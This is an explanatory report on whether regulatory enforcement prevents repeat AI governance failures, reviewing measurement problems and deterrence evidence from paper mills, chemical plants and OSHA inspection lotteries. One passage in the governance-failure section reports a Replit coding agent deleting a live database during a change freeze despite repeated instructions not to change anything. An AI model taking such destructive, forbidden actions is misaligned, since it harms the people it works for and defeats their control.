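# Do enforcement actions stop organizations from repeating AI governance failures?

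## What counts as a repeat failure, and how it is measured

An enforcement action is any formal step that a regulator or court takes against a named organization, such as a warning, order, fine, settlement or judgment. Regulators take these steps partly to punish and partly to prevent a repeat. Researchers have studied for decades whether enforcement prevents repeats by following polluting factories, dangerous workplaces and companies convicted of crimes, and more recently firms that mishandled personal data. Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) came under enforcement later, and researchers know much less about what they do afterwards.

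A repeat failure is a further breach by an organization already subject to an enforcement action, arising from the same rule or the same underlying weakness. To count repeat failures, someone has to find the breaches, decide which ones are alike, and decide which legal body is "the organization". Each step can change the count by a large factor.

### Enforcement actions and AI governance failures

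Regulators have a wide choice of actions. Article 99 of the EU AI Act (*Chapter XII Penalties*) requires member states to lay down penalties for breaches, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents, also lists mandatory audits, suspensions, bans on government purchases and export controls.

Many cases end in a negotiated agreement. In a consent order, an organization accepts binding terms from a regulator, and breaching them later carries separate penalties. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspend criminal charges if the organization meets certain conditions. Either may include an independent assessor or monitor who checks and reports on compliance, so the organization can spend years under closer observation than its competitors.

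An AI governance failure is an organization's failure to meet a duty to assess, control, monitor or disclose what its AI systems do. A single wrong output is not a governance failure in itself. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records that in July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The deletion was an error, but whether it was also a governance failure depends on whether anyone had assessed what the agent could reach, limited its permissions or monitored it beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance Part 2* (2025) similarly distinguishes institutional and procedural failures from performance failures.

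No governance system prevents every error, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators therefore struggle to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures. In practice, on that account, the duty shrinks to something like due diligence. A second failure then weighs more than the first, because it is evidence that the diligence was missing. (It is weaker evidence against an organization that runs thousands of AI systems than against one that runs two.)

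Public records are a poor guide to how common such failures are. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, coded 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. They found no evidence in 77.1% of the cases of the monitoring after release that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. That figure surely overstates breaches of law, because the sample starts in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act, and a news story can easily omit monitoring that took place.

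### Which breaches are alike

Suppose a regulator fines a lender for scoring loan applicants with an AI system that it never tested for discrimination. Any of these later events could pass for a repeat:

- The lender goes on using the same untested scoring system (same rule, same product).
- The lender tests the scoring system, then launches an untested AI tool for screening job applicants (same rule, new product).
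- The lender fails to report a serious incident with its customer chatbot, because it has still put nobody in charge of AI systems after launch (new rule, same internal weakness).

Older fields of regulation have had to decide which of these to count. The *Field Operations Manual*, the handbook for inspectors at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), defines a repeated violation by the hazard. The employer must already have a citation for the same or a "substantially similar" hazard, and that citation must have become final before the new violation. Breaking the same rule twice usually counts as a repeat, but not always. An employer that once failed to require safety footwear and now fails to require hard hats has broken the same standard twice, but OSHA does not call this a repeat because the hazards differ. Violations of two different standards can count as a repeat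 if the hazards match. If the employer never fixed the original hazard, OSHA treats it as a failure to abate; a repeat requires that the employer fixed the hazard and it came back.

A US appeals court remarked, in an opinion available on Justia, that it "would be nice if OSHA would make clear" what a repeated violation is. OSHA (1999) counts a violation as repeated if the same employer has committed at least one substantially similar violation before.

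Under data protection law, authorities look more closely at the organization. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Under its guidelines on fines, authorities should give most weight to earlier infringements on the same subject matter. But they must also consider infringements on a different subject committed "in the same manner", since these can point to persisting internal problems. The guidelines give the example of a company that keeps ignoring its own data protection officer. In another hypothetical case, a sports club uses facial recognition to identify customers without a valid legal ground, two years after a fine for fingerprint turnstiles at a different location. The authority treats this as a repeat and raises the fine from €2 million to €2.6 million. Companies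 that keep launching AI systems will probably repeat failures most often in this way, by breaking the same rule with a new product.

The US Justice Department puts the most emphasis on internal weaknesses. Its prosecutors ask whether the old and new conduct involved the same people or had the same root cause, and whether both reflect broader weaknesses in the company's compliance culture.

For AI governance, the most interesting repeat failures are those that share an underlying weakness, because an enforcement action should have removed that weakness. This kind of repeat is also the easiest to define too broadly, since almost any two failures at one company have a common root cause if the analyst describes it as "poor oversight". A usable count needs a definition of how specific the shared weakness must be. For example, both failures might have to involve the same missing approval step.

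Repeat failures are harder to define for software than for physical equipment such as turnstiles and hard hats. If a developer (the organization that builds a model or system) withdraws one version and releases the next with the same untested feature, a regulator could call that the same product or a new one, and a failure to abate or a repeat. The AI Incident Database's concept of a "variant" does not settle this. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that a variant is an event with causes, harms and system characteristics similar to those of an earlier incident. The definition does not require the same organization to be involved, so the same chatbot flaw at two unconnected companies would count as a variant but not as a repeat failure.

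The measured repeat rate also depends on the time window. OSHA generally looks back five years. Justice Department prosecutors give less weight to criminal resolutions more than ten years old and civil ones more than five. The EDPB sets no fixed period but gives infringements less weight as they age. An organization with a constant 20% chance of violating each year has a 20% chance of a repeat within one year and a 67% chance within five, so two studies using those windows could report different rates for identical behavior.

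### Site, company or group

A hypothetical corporate group owns companies A and B. Over five years, regulators sanction three violations at A and two at B, one after another and each at a different site. Counting by site gives five first offenders and no repeats. Counting by company gives three repeats, two at A and one at B. Counting by group gives four.

OSHA counts repeat violations by employer across the country. For the gravest hazards, its managers look up the employer's citations at all its sites in the same industry. They leave out citations from states that run their own safety programs, so an employer with a bad record in one of those states can appear to have no violations in the federal count. The EDPB treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one undertaking when it works out the maximum fine, and presumes that a parent owning all or nearly all of a subsidiary controls it. But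 it bases any increase for past infringements on the record of the organization responsible for the data. US prosecutors may look at the whole corporate family, but they discount affiliates that share neither management nor compliance staff. They also give minimal weight to past misconduct by a company the group has since bought and properly integrated.

The number of repeat AI failures also depends on whether they are counted by developer or by deployer, the organization that puts the system to use. If fifty hospitals each have one failure with the same developer's system, counting by developer gives forty-nine repeats, while counting by deployer gives none. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) assembles 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 and codes which organizations provided or deployed the systems involved.

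### When a penalty should deter

Specific deterrence is a sanction's effect on the later conduct of the organization that received it, and general deterrence is its effect on other organizations that see it. Repeat failures bear on specific deterrence, which general deterrence makes harder to measure. If a fine leads every firm in an industry to improve equally, comparing the fined firm with its competitors will show no effect.

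The standard theory of both goes back to the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. In the summary by Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, a firm weighs the expected costs of breaking a rule against the expected benefits. With p for the probability of detection and punishment, F for the penalty and G for the gain from violating, the penalty deters if

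$$p \times F > G$$

Suppose a developer saves €2 million by skipping a required assessment and has a 10% chance of being caught. A €5 million fine has an expected cost of €0.5 million, so skipping the assessment is profitable. To make it unprofitable, the regulator would have to raise the fine above €20 million, or keep it at €5 million and catch more than 40% of violators. The EDPB likewise holds that the likelihood of a fine matters along with its size, and lets authorities apply a "deterrence multiplier".

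Under this condition, a fine already paid gives a purely calculating firm no reason to change, because the money is gone whatever the firm does next. The firm changes only if the sanction also leads the regulator to watch it more closely (p rises), makes a second penalty larger (F rises), or has already made it pay for the missing controls, so that violating saves less (G falls). The sanction may also show the firm that it had underestimated p. On this theory, an enforcement action that does none of these things should have no specific deterrent effect.

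The theory also assumes that somebody made a choice. Shimshack lists managers' knowledge, their attitudes and the organization's structure as influences that the economic model leaves out. These may matter a good deal when the failure is that an organization doesn't know what its AI systems do.

### Why raw reoffending rates mislead

The obvious measure, the share of sanctioned organizations that violate again, can make sanctions look effective when they do nothing. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 20% chance of violating in any year, and sanctions have no effect. In the first year about 200 violate, and the regulator sanctions them all. In the second year about 40 of those 200 violate again, so the regulator can announce an 80% improvement among the organizations it punished. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by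 a more ordinary one even if nobody does anything. Comparing the two groups reveals the error, since about 160 of the 800 unsanctioned organizations also violate in the second year, the same 20% rate.

Comparing sanctioned organizations with unsanctioned ones can make ineffective sanctions look harmful when some organizations are more likely to violate than others. Suppose half of 1,000 organizations have a 10% chance of a violation each year and the other half have a 30% chance. About 200 will violate in the first year, 150 of them from the higher-risk half. If all 200 are sanctioned and the sanctions have no effect, about 50 of them (25%) will violate again the next year, compared with just under 19% of the other 800. Regulators increase this bias when they sensibly target the worst offenders, as OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* did by concentrating inspections on employers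 with willful, repeated or unabated violations. The more accurately a regulator identifies the worst offenders, the worse its sanctions look in this comparison.

Better detection can hide a real drop in violations. Suppose that after a wave of enforcement, the true share of violators halves from 40% to 20%, while the regulator, with more staff and monitors, doubles its detection rate from 30% to 60%. The recorded violation rate is 12% both before (40% times 30%) and after (20% times 60%). If detection falls instead, for instance because firms learn to stop reporting their own breaches, enforcement can look more effective than it was.

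Counts of AI incidents depend heavily on outside attention, which a fine attracts. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators brought to light 456 of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a second problem, in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. That monitor builds its entries from news reports in four-day windows, so one incident can become several entries when stories about it appear months or years later. A fine prompts new stories about the original failure, and a careless count could record those stories as a repeat.

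### Designs that get round these problems

The commonest repair is statistical. Shimshack (2008), in the methods volume of *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, sets out the usual model:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \delta D_{it} + \beta X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The outcome y could be whether facility i broke its permit in period t. The term α absorbs permanent differences between facilities, and γ absorbs changes common to all facilities in a period. D records whether the regulator acted against the facility in the recent past, X holds other control variables, ε is the error, and δ is the effect of interest. Because D covers only past actions, pollution in period t cannot have caused it. Shimshack notes that the model also minimizes regression to the mean, because it compares periods after an action with all periods without one, not just the bad period before it.

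That is fair for long records but quite wrong for short ones. For the first 1,000 organizations, where sanctions do nothing, fitting the model to T periods with the previous period's sanction as D gives an estimated effect of about −1/T instead of zero, because each organization's own average includes the bad periods that drew the sanctions. The error is under one percentage point with 120 monthly observations, but 20 points with five yearly ones, which is as large as the entire violation rate. Organizations sanctioned over AI have short records, so this error matters when the method is applied to them.

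The stronger designs look for places where something other than past conduct decides who faces enforcement:

- In an inspection lottery, a regulator draws names at random, so the chosen and the passed-over differ only by luck. Workplace safety researchers have used these. A lottery measures the effect of an inspection and whatever follows from it, though, since no regulator hands out fines by lot.
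- A cutoff works where a rule treats near-identical cases differently. An employer whose last OSHA citation became final four years and eleven months ago risks a "repeated" label, and one a few months past the five-year limit generally does not. Comparing employers just either side isolates the threat of a tougher penalty, provided they cannot choose their side.
- A sudden change in penalty policy lets researchers compare conduct before and after, ideally against organizations that the change did not touch. Shimshack's 2007 review cites a study of one such jump in fines for hazardous waste, and notes that it could not separate specific from general deterrence.

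None of the three corrects for changes in detection. To do that, a study needs an outcome that does not depend on the regulator looking, such as injuries or measured emissions. A study also needs about 200 sanctioned organizations and 200 comparable unsanctioned ones to reliably detect a fall in yearly violations from 20% to 10%, by the usual statistical conventions.

### What exists for AI

Two searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 and one general web search found no study that estimates the effect of enforcement on repeat AI failures. These searches were modest and could have missed a paper in a law or economics journal. The work they did find falls short of such an estimate in different ways.

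Mumtaz and colleagues look at each incident once and do not follow the organization afterwards. Kumar and colleagues state that their 487 records cannot support failure rates or causal effects, because nobody knows how many systems were running without incident. Their figures also depend on which publishers are included. In their main group, 24% of the records involve real harm, but the share rises to 31% without one prolific publisher. *Whose Risks Count?* comes closest to having the data needed to count repeat offenders, since it identifies the organizations, but its unit of analysis is the incident.

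Other researchers catalogue what happened after an incident. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) judges the responses against theories of justice and finds that they often lack clear accountability and rarely confront systemic causes. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* sorts the responses by type but does not record whether the failure happened again. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a regulator that imposes sanctions, but it assumes that a sanction lowers a developer's research efficiency and cuts its funding by a tenth. The simulation can show what follows from these effects, but not whether real sanctions have them.

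The closest attempt at an estimate comes from data protection. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) examines visits to 1,104 websites around the time of one prominent GDPR fine. The paper acknowledges that studying a single event during an existing trend cannot isolate the effect of enforcement. It also measures website use, which is weak evidence of whether anyone broke the law again.

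## What polluting plants do after a sanction

Large American factories that discharge wastewater have to measure it every month and send the figures to a regulator, whether or not an inspector visits. Researchers can therefore see unpunished violations and follow a plant's discharges for years before and after a fine. Few other fields allow such a good test of specific deterrence. The results suggest that fines reduce later violations, but that checking only whether the fined plant improved more than others can miss most of the effect.

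### Paper mills after a fine

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 regulatory authorities, mostly state agencies, from 1988 to 1996. It looks at two pollutants that all such mills produce: suspended solids, and organic waste, which uses up a river's oxygen as it decays. Compliance was generally high, with about 2% of the mills exceeding a limit in an average month, although 99 of the 217 did so at least once. Over the nine years, regulators made 2,132 inspections, took 44 formal actions short of a fine (such as orders and notices of non-compliance) and issued 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

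Their model predicts whether a given pipe exceeds its limit for a given pollutant in a given month. In simplified form it is

$$y^*_{it} = \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 S_{it} + \beta_3 X_{it} + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

and a violation occurs when y* is above zero. A is 1 if the regulator fined any mill in its jurisdiction in the past twelve months, including mill i. S is 1 only if it fined mill i itself. X holds everything else (older fines, inspections, other formal actions, mill size, season, local conditions), α stands for lasting differences between mills, and ε for chance. So β₁ is the effect of a fine on every mill in the state, and β₂ is whatever extra effect it has on the mill that paid.

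They estimated β₁ at −0.509, which is clearly different from zero, and β₂ at −0.066, which is not. They then compared the state's predicted violation rate with and without each fine. On average, a fine cut violations across the state by about 64% in the following year, with a range of 31% to 75% depending on the state. Adding the fined mill's own extra response raised the average only to 67%. A much cruder comparison of years after a fine with other years gives 62%.

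The evidence that fines work is stronger than the evidence that neighboring mills respond nearly as much as the fined mill. The data include only 24 fines, so the 95% confidence interval for β₂, the difference between the two responses, is wide, running from roughly −0.47 to +0.34. On the model's scale, the fined mill's response could be anywhere from about a third of its neighbors' to almost twice theirs.

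### Why neighbors make a bad comparison

Suppose ten mills in a state each exceed a limit in 2% of months, and the regulator fines one of them. If the estimates above are right, the fined mill's rate falls to about 0.66% and the others' to about 0.72%. A researcher who compares the fined mill with the other nine will credit the fine with a reduction of 0.06 percentage points, when it cut the fined mill's rate by 1.34 points. A difference of 0.06 points would be too small to distinguish from random variation, so the researcher would probably report that the fine had no effect.

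A fine can deter plants that weren't fined, an effect called general deterrence. If those plants are the comparison group, a study could find no difference between them and the fined plant whether the fine deterred all of them or none. Shimshack and Ward argue that earlier studies may have seriously underestimated the effect of fines because they looked only at the sanctioned plant. Counts of repeat offenders have the same problem, since a fine that prevents a second offense at one plant may also prevent first offenses at the plants around it.

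Plants in other states are a cleaner comparison than plants in the same state. In a study that Shimshack summarizes, Gray and Shadbegian looked at air pollution from 521 factories near three large US cities. Inspections improved compliance by about the same amount at the inspected plant and at nearby plants in the same state, but not at nearby plants across the state line. States differ in other ways, so it also helps to compare each state with itself in years without a recent fine, roughly as Shimshack and Ward did.

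One explanation is that mills don't know how willing their regulator is to punish, so they update their estimate when they see it punish someone. A fine paid by a nearby mill gives them much the same information as one of their own. This fits the theory that firms are calculating and respond only to the penalties they currently expect.

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 firms in eight industries and found that 89% could recall an enforcement action against another company. About 63% had taken some environmental step after hearing of one. But respondents often couldn't remember the size of the penalty, and in follow-up interviews only a few described a specific step to avoid the same violation. More often, managers said that another firm's fine had focused their attention on environmental matters. A fine may therefore work partly as a reminder to other firms.

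### Inspections, warnings, fines and prosecutions

The effects of inspections and fines are hard to compare because regulators use them on different plants for different reasons. In the paper mill data, mills with more inspections in the past year had more violations, presumably because inspectors go where they expect trouble. Shimshack and Ward corrected for this by using inspections of other mills in the same month to predict inspections of a given mill. They reasoned that a busy month for inspectors has nothing to do with their suspicions about any one mill. After this and other corrections, inspections reduced violations, though by much less than fines did.

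The results on air pollution point to a weakness in this correction. If inspecting a mill's neighbors directly changes the mill's behavior, the method wrongly credits some of that change to the mill's own inspections, so the size of the inspection effect is uncertain.

Other studies of inspections, again in Shimshack's summary, mostly find that they help:

- At 77 US paper mills in the early 1980s, discharges of organic waste fell by as much as 20% in the quarter after an inspection.
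- At 47 Canadian mills, inspections and the threat of them cut the same pollutant by about 28%.
- At factories in one Chinese city, an inspection reduced common water pollutants by only 0.4% to 1.2%.

Formal actions short of a fine had no detectable effect on the paper mills, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect close to that of a fine. However, Gray and Deily found that such actions substantially improved air pollution compliance at 41 US steelmakers in the 1980s. The results may differ because warnings work where firms expect a fine to follow, and regulators fined so few paper mills that a warning may not have seemed like much of a threat.

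Issuing a fine seems to matter more than its size. Shimshack and Ward found that a 1% larger fine was associated with only 0.11% fewer violations. If that holds over a wide range of fines, doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%, compared with 64% for issuing one. The ten- to twentyfold increase in the maximum hazardous waste fine mentioned earlier reduced the probability of a violation by only about 15%.

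The threat of a lawsuit seems to reduce pollution more than the lawsuit itself. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov studied 249 power plants between 1996 and 2000, when the government was suing operators over upgrades to old plants. Plants at high risk of a suit cut their sulfur dioxide emissions, but actually being sued led to little further reduction.

The evidence on criminal cases is thin, but it comes closest to the question of repeat failures. Miller followed repeat offenses by US companies from 1970 to 1997. Administrative penalties, which agencies impose themselves and which are usually smaller than civil penalties from a court, reduced repeat offenses about as much. Criminal enforcement appeared to reduce them most. Shimshack calls all of these results extremely preliminary.

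### Cutting pollution below the legal limit

Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, extended the data to 251 mills and to 2004, and measured how much the mills discharged instead of whether they broke the limit. The average mill discharged 38% of the organic waste and 31% of the solids that its permit allowed. In the year after a fine on another mill in the state, average discharges fell by about 6% for organic waste and 8% for solids, although in the simplest theory a mill that far below its limit has no reason to react to another mill's fine. Discharges fell across the whole range, from the cleaner mills to the dirtier ones.

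A mill's discharges are partly random because it cleans its wastewater with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, often in open-air basins. About half of the organic waste violations came from mills whose typical discharge was below half the limit. A mill that becomes more worried about fines therefore aims lower, to leave a margin for bad months. Consistent with this, mills with a higher risk of accidentally breaking the organic waste limit responded more. Solids probably fell as a side effect, since the same treatment removes both pollutants.

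In this study, the fined mill cut its discharges by about 15% for organic waste and 29% for solids, two to four times as much as its neighbors did. This is some of the best evidence of specific deterrence in the literature, although Shimshack and Ward put more weight on the smaller response of the neighbors, because there are so many of them.

The 2005 and 2008 results are hard to reconcile. If every mill cut its discharges by 7%, only mills less than about 8% over the limit would come back into compliance, which would not remove two-thirds of violations. The rest of the drop would have to come from larger cuts by the worst polluters. The 2008 results suggest this happened, since the cut in solids near the top of the range was more than 2.5 times the cut near the bottom.

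### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2005 study, a fine reduced violations statewide by 64% in the first year but only 27% in the second. The effect of an inspection faded even faster. Shimshack concludes that a regulator's reputation loses more than half its deterrent value within two years, so regulators have to keep enforcing to keep compliance up. Yet only eight of the 23 authorities issued any fines, and the 24 fines average about one per authority every nine years.

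The speed of the decay is uncertain, because the second-year estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero or from values well above 27%. Shimshack's later analysis of several industries found slower decay. After a fine on another plant in the same state, solids from inorganic chemical plants fell by 24% in the first year and 17% in the second. For oil refineries, the figures were about 20% and 11%. At paper mills, the reduction in organic waste grew from about 4% to 10%.

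### Chemical plants and Mexican factories

The economist Dietrich Earnhart extended this work to the chemical industry. In a paper in *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), the proceedings of a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) workshop, Earnhart tried to separate the effect of a plant's own inspections and penalties from the effect of the threat of them. Earnhart measured the threat by how often regulators acted against similar plants in the same place and period. Earnhart also points out that a fine gives a company nothing back, while a court order to install better equipment may leave it with better controls. Courts had issued too few such orders to chemical plants to allow a test of this difference.

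Glicksman and Earnhart later found, according to Shimshack, that both inspections and enforcement actions reduced chemical plants' discharges. They found no consistent difference between state and federal actions, or between agency and court penalties. They also surveyed 1,003 plants and received 267 replies. About 87% of respondents said inspections were definitely or probably effective, and nearly 75% said fines were an effective deterrent. This ranks inspections above fines, the reverse of the paper mill data, though managers' opinions are weaker evidence than discharge records.

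The same approach can also give misleading results. Shimshack's analysis covered air pollution at more than 3,000 plants in five industries, and compliance was worse after an enforcement action in all five. Shimshack attributes this to regulators acting against plants whose performance is already deteriorating, which the method can't fully correct for. The estimates for neighboring plants were much more stable, because a regulator's decision to fine one plant depends less on what the others are doing. The exception was steel, where discharges of solids rose after another plant was fined.

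*Environmental deterrence in developing countries* (Chakraborti, 2022) covers 3,436 plants in Mexico that reported toxic releases into water between 2004 and 2015. Mexican law set no limit on how much each plant could release. Inspectors mainly checked permits and measurement records, and fined plants paid an average of only about $119 a year. Even so, the largest estimate is that a serious violation followed by a fine cut a plant's releases by about 40%, though the result is only weakly significant in that version of the model. The paper gives this figure as 52% because it reads the coefficient of −0.516 directly as a percentage, although the outcome is a logarithm. Chakraborti suggests that bad publicity matters more than the money, and that plants may also change their practices to earn environmental certificates, which let them avoid fines and inspections.

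Fines on other plants seem to have a much smaller effect in Mexico than in the US, but the difference may be smaller than the headline numbers suggest. In Mexico, a 1% increase in fines on other plants in the municipality reduced a plant's releases by 0.05% to 0.1%. The comparable figure for US paper mills is 0.11% fewer violations for a 1% larger fine. A study in Uruguay found that fines on other plants had no significant effect, while more visible actions such as plant closures did.

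### Can regulators trust the plants' own figures?

Nearly all of these results rest on self-reported discharges, and a fine may lead managers to hide pollution instead of reducing it. *Who Pays When Shared Infrastructure Fails* (2026) cites field evidence from India that polluters can produce a false compliance record when whoever measures the pollution has a reason to misreport. In Uruguay, plants reported higher discharges when municipal inspectors were present.

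Shimshack and Ward give several reasons to doubt that mills understate their pollution. Deliberate misreporting is a crime in the US, and the employees responsible can go to prison, whereas the company pays the fine for excess pollution. An EPA review found the database accurate. Shimshack and Ward also tested whether reported violations rise in months when an inspector is there to check, as they should if mills normally understate their pollution. They found no significant rise, either in general or in the year after a fine.

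That test is weaker evidence against misreporting than it seems. The estimated effect of an inspector's presence was positive, as it would be if mills misreported. The margin of error was also so wide that the test could have missed misreporting as large as the effect of a fine. Inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, so a mill could clean up for the visit. The legal penalties are probably a better reason to trust the mills' reports, but they apply only where prosecutors enforce them.

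In Mexico, plants became more likely to file a report at all after inspections and fines, so enforcement could raise total reported pollution while actual pollution fell. Chakraborti therefore models the decision to report separately.

### The drop in US enforcement in 2025

Recent changes at EPA could provide a new test. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) reports 2,127 concluded civil cases, the most in nine years, and over $652 million in civil penalties. But 87% of the air pollution cases closed in 2025 began before the change of administration, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*. *Making America Polluted Again*, by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, compares 24 measures of enforcement over two decades and finds 14 at their weakest or second weakest in 2025. In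 December 2025, EPA also adopted a "compliance first" policy of working with suspected violators before taking formal action, Inside Climate News reports.

These figures count the regulator's actions, not what plants did afterward. If the paper mill results still hold, violations should start to rise within a year or two, especially where EPA enforces the rules instead of a state agency. However, Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement* (2025) notes that air pollution kept falling during earlier declines in enforcement, perhaps because EPA had learned to concentrate on the worst violations and because enforcement is only one of the reasons firms comply. Monthly discharge reports should show whether violations rise, provided that plants keep reporting honestly when fewer inspectors visit.

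## How long workplace safety inspections and penalties keep working

The paper mill studies suggest that the effect of a fine fades by more than half within two years, but that estimate is based on 24 fines. Workplace safety studies offer better evidence on how long effects last, because two US regulators chose some of the sites they inspected at random. Many inspections end in a citation (a formal finding that the employer broke a rule) and a penalty, but an inspection is not itself an enforcement action. Most of these studies count injuries, so they can show that a workplace became safer but not that it stopped breaking the rules.

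### The California lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. All were single-site firms, averaging about 34 employees. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. These figures imply that the average claim cost about 18% less, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular.

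In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the team examined. The team used insurance claims to count injuries because an inspection can change how carefully an employer fills in its own injury log. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

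The California study provides slightly weaker evidence than a true lottery would. CLEAR, a US Labor Department program that grades research, rated the study's evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw and lost. They had to build the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

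### The federal lottery

OSHA ran a larger lottery through its Site-Specific Targeting program, which aimed inspections at workplaces with high injury rates from 1999 to 2014. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces and put the 3,500 or so with the highest rates on a primary list and roughly the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Researchers have the full lists. Most local offices had too few inspectors to cover a whole list, so an office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software picked that many sites at random. Inspectors arrived unannounced, and OSHA didn't tell sites beforehand that they were on a list.

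Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 establishments in OSHA's inspection lotteries from 2001 to 2010. Sites selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries (those causing days away from work) than sites not selected, over the inspection year and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the selected sites, so the estimated reduction per inspected site was about 4%.

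*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a much larger effect from the same program: 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. Much of the difference is probably because OSHA inspected 28% of the sites not selected in the random draw within the next four years anyway, and the 4% figure is not adjusted for those inspections.

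Counting only inspections completed before each year began, the winners were on average about 40 percentage points more likely than the losers to have had one. In the 2023 analysis, the winners had about 3.4% fewer injuries. Dividing 3.4% by 0.40 gives a rough estimate of 9% fewer injuries per inspection.

The 9% estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the effect of being selected in the draw runs from 0.2% to 6.6%, so by the same rough calculation one inspection could prevent anywhere from almost no injuries to about 17% of them.

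The 9% figure is also an average over five years, so it doesn't show how the effect changed during that time. A steady effect of 9% a year would give the same average as one that fades from 20% to 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%.

### What happens after the first year

*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) studies the same program using its cutoffs instead of its lottery. In one cycle, a site went on the primary list if more than 15 of every 100 full-time workers had an injury or illness that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer. Sites just above the cutoff were about 23 percentage points more likely to be inspected than sites just below it, so any difference in later injuries between the two groups should come from the inspections.

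Over four years, the average rate at sites above the cutoff fell from 19.1 cases per 100 workers to 9.5, although OSHA had inspected only 30% of them under the program. Much of that drop is regression to the mean, and some reflects a general decline in injuries, so tracking only these sites would have badly overstated the effect of inspections.

Li and Singleton estimate that, at the cutoff, an inspection prevented 1.6 to 1.8 cases per 100 workers in the calendar year after the inspection cycle, a reduction of about 20%. They found no effect in the second and third years. They suggest that the benefit may be short-lived, but note that their estimates for those years are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

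The "first year" in this study can begin more than a year after the inspection. One cycle of inspections ran from April 2004 to August 2005, and the outcome was the injury rate for 2006. An inspection early in the cycle therefore still had an effect around two years later, so the benefit may have lasted roughly as long as the effect of a paper mill's fine.

Results also varied from year to year. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) included a cutoff study of 7,045 worksites around 2008. Li and Singleton report that the study's estimate was small and not statistically significant, and that they got the same result when they limited their own data to that cycle.

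| Study | Comparison | Fall in injuries | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 409 inspected firms and 409 matched firms | 9.4% | Average after inspection, with signs of an effect for at least five years |
| Johnson and colleagues, lottery | Sites that won and lost the draw | 9% per inspection | Average over five years |
| Johnson and colleagues, cutoff | Sites just above and below the cutoff | About 22% per inspection | The following year |
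| Li and Singleton | Sites just above and below the cutoff | About 20% per inspection | First year after the cycle, none detected in the next two |

Johnson and colleagues also got about 22% when they applied the cutoff method to their own data (third row), so the gap between 9% and 20% comes mainly from the method and not from the researchers. They give two reasons for the gap. The cutoff method measures only sites near the cutoff, which may respond more than others, and it looks only one year ahead. Chance could also explain the gap, because the 22% estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to a cut of more than 40%.

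The studies disagree more about how long the effect lasts. In the lottery data, the 2.4 injuries prevented are 9% of the total, so a typical site had about 27 serious injuries in five years, or 5.3 a year. An inspection that cut injuries by 20% for one year and had no effect after that would prevent about one injury. The lottery estimate therefore implies that some of the benefit lasted, as the California study found. The effect is most likely large in the first year or two and smaller after that, but none of these studies measures precisely how fast it shrinks.

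### Why inspections work at all

The economic theory of deterrence doesn't easily explain these results. A site that had recently had a full safety inspection was not eligible for another under the federal program for two years, or three from 2009. Injuries fell even though a calculating manager who knew this could have relaxed after the inspector left.

Inspected sites faced a higher penalty if an inspector found the same hazard again, and workers could still trigger an inspection by complaining, so the threat of enforcement remained. But Johnson and colleagues also tested directly whether the threat had an effect. Crossing the cutoff for the primary list raised a site's chance of inspection by about 31 percentage points. Among sites above the cutoff that OSHA did not inspect, injuries the following year were the same as among sites just below it.

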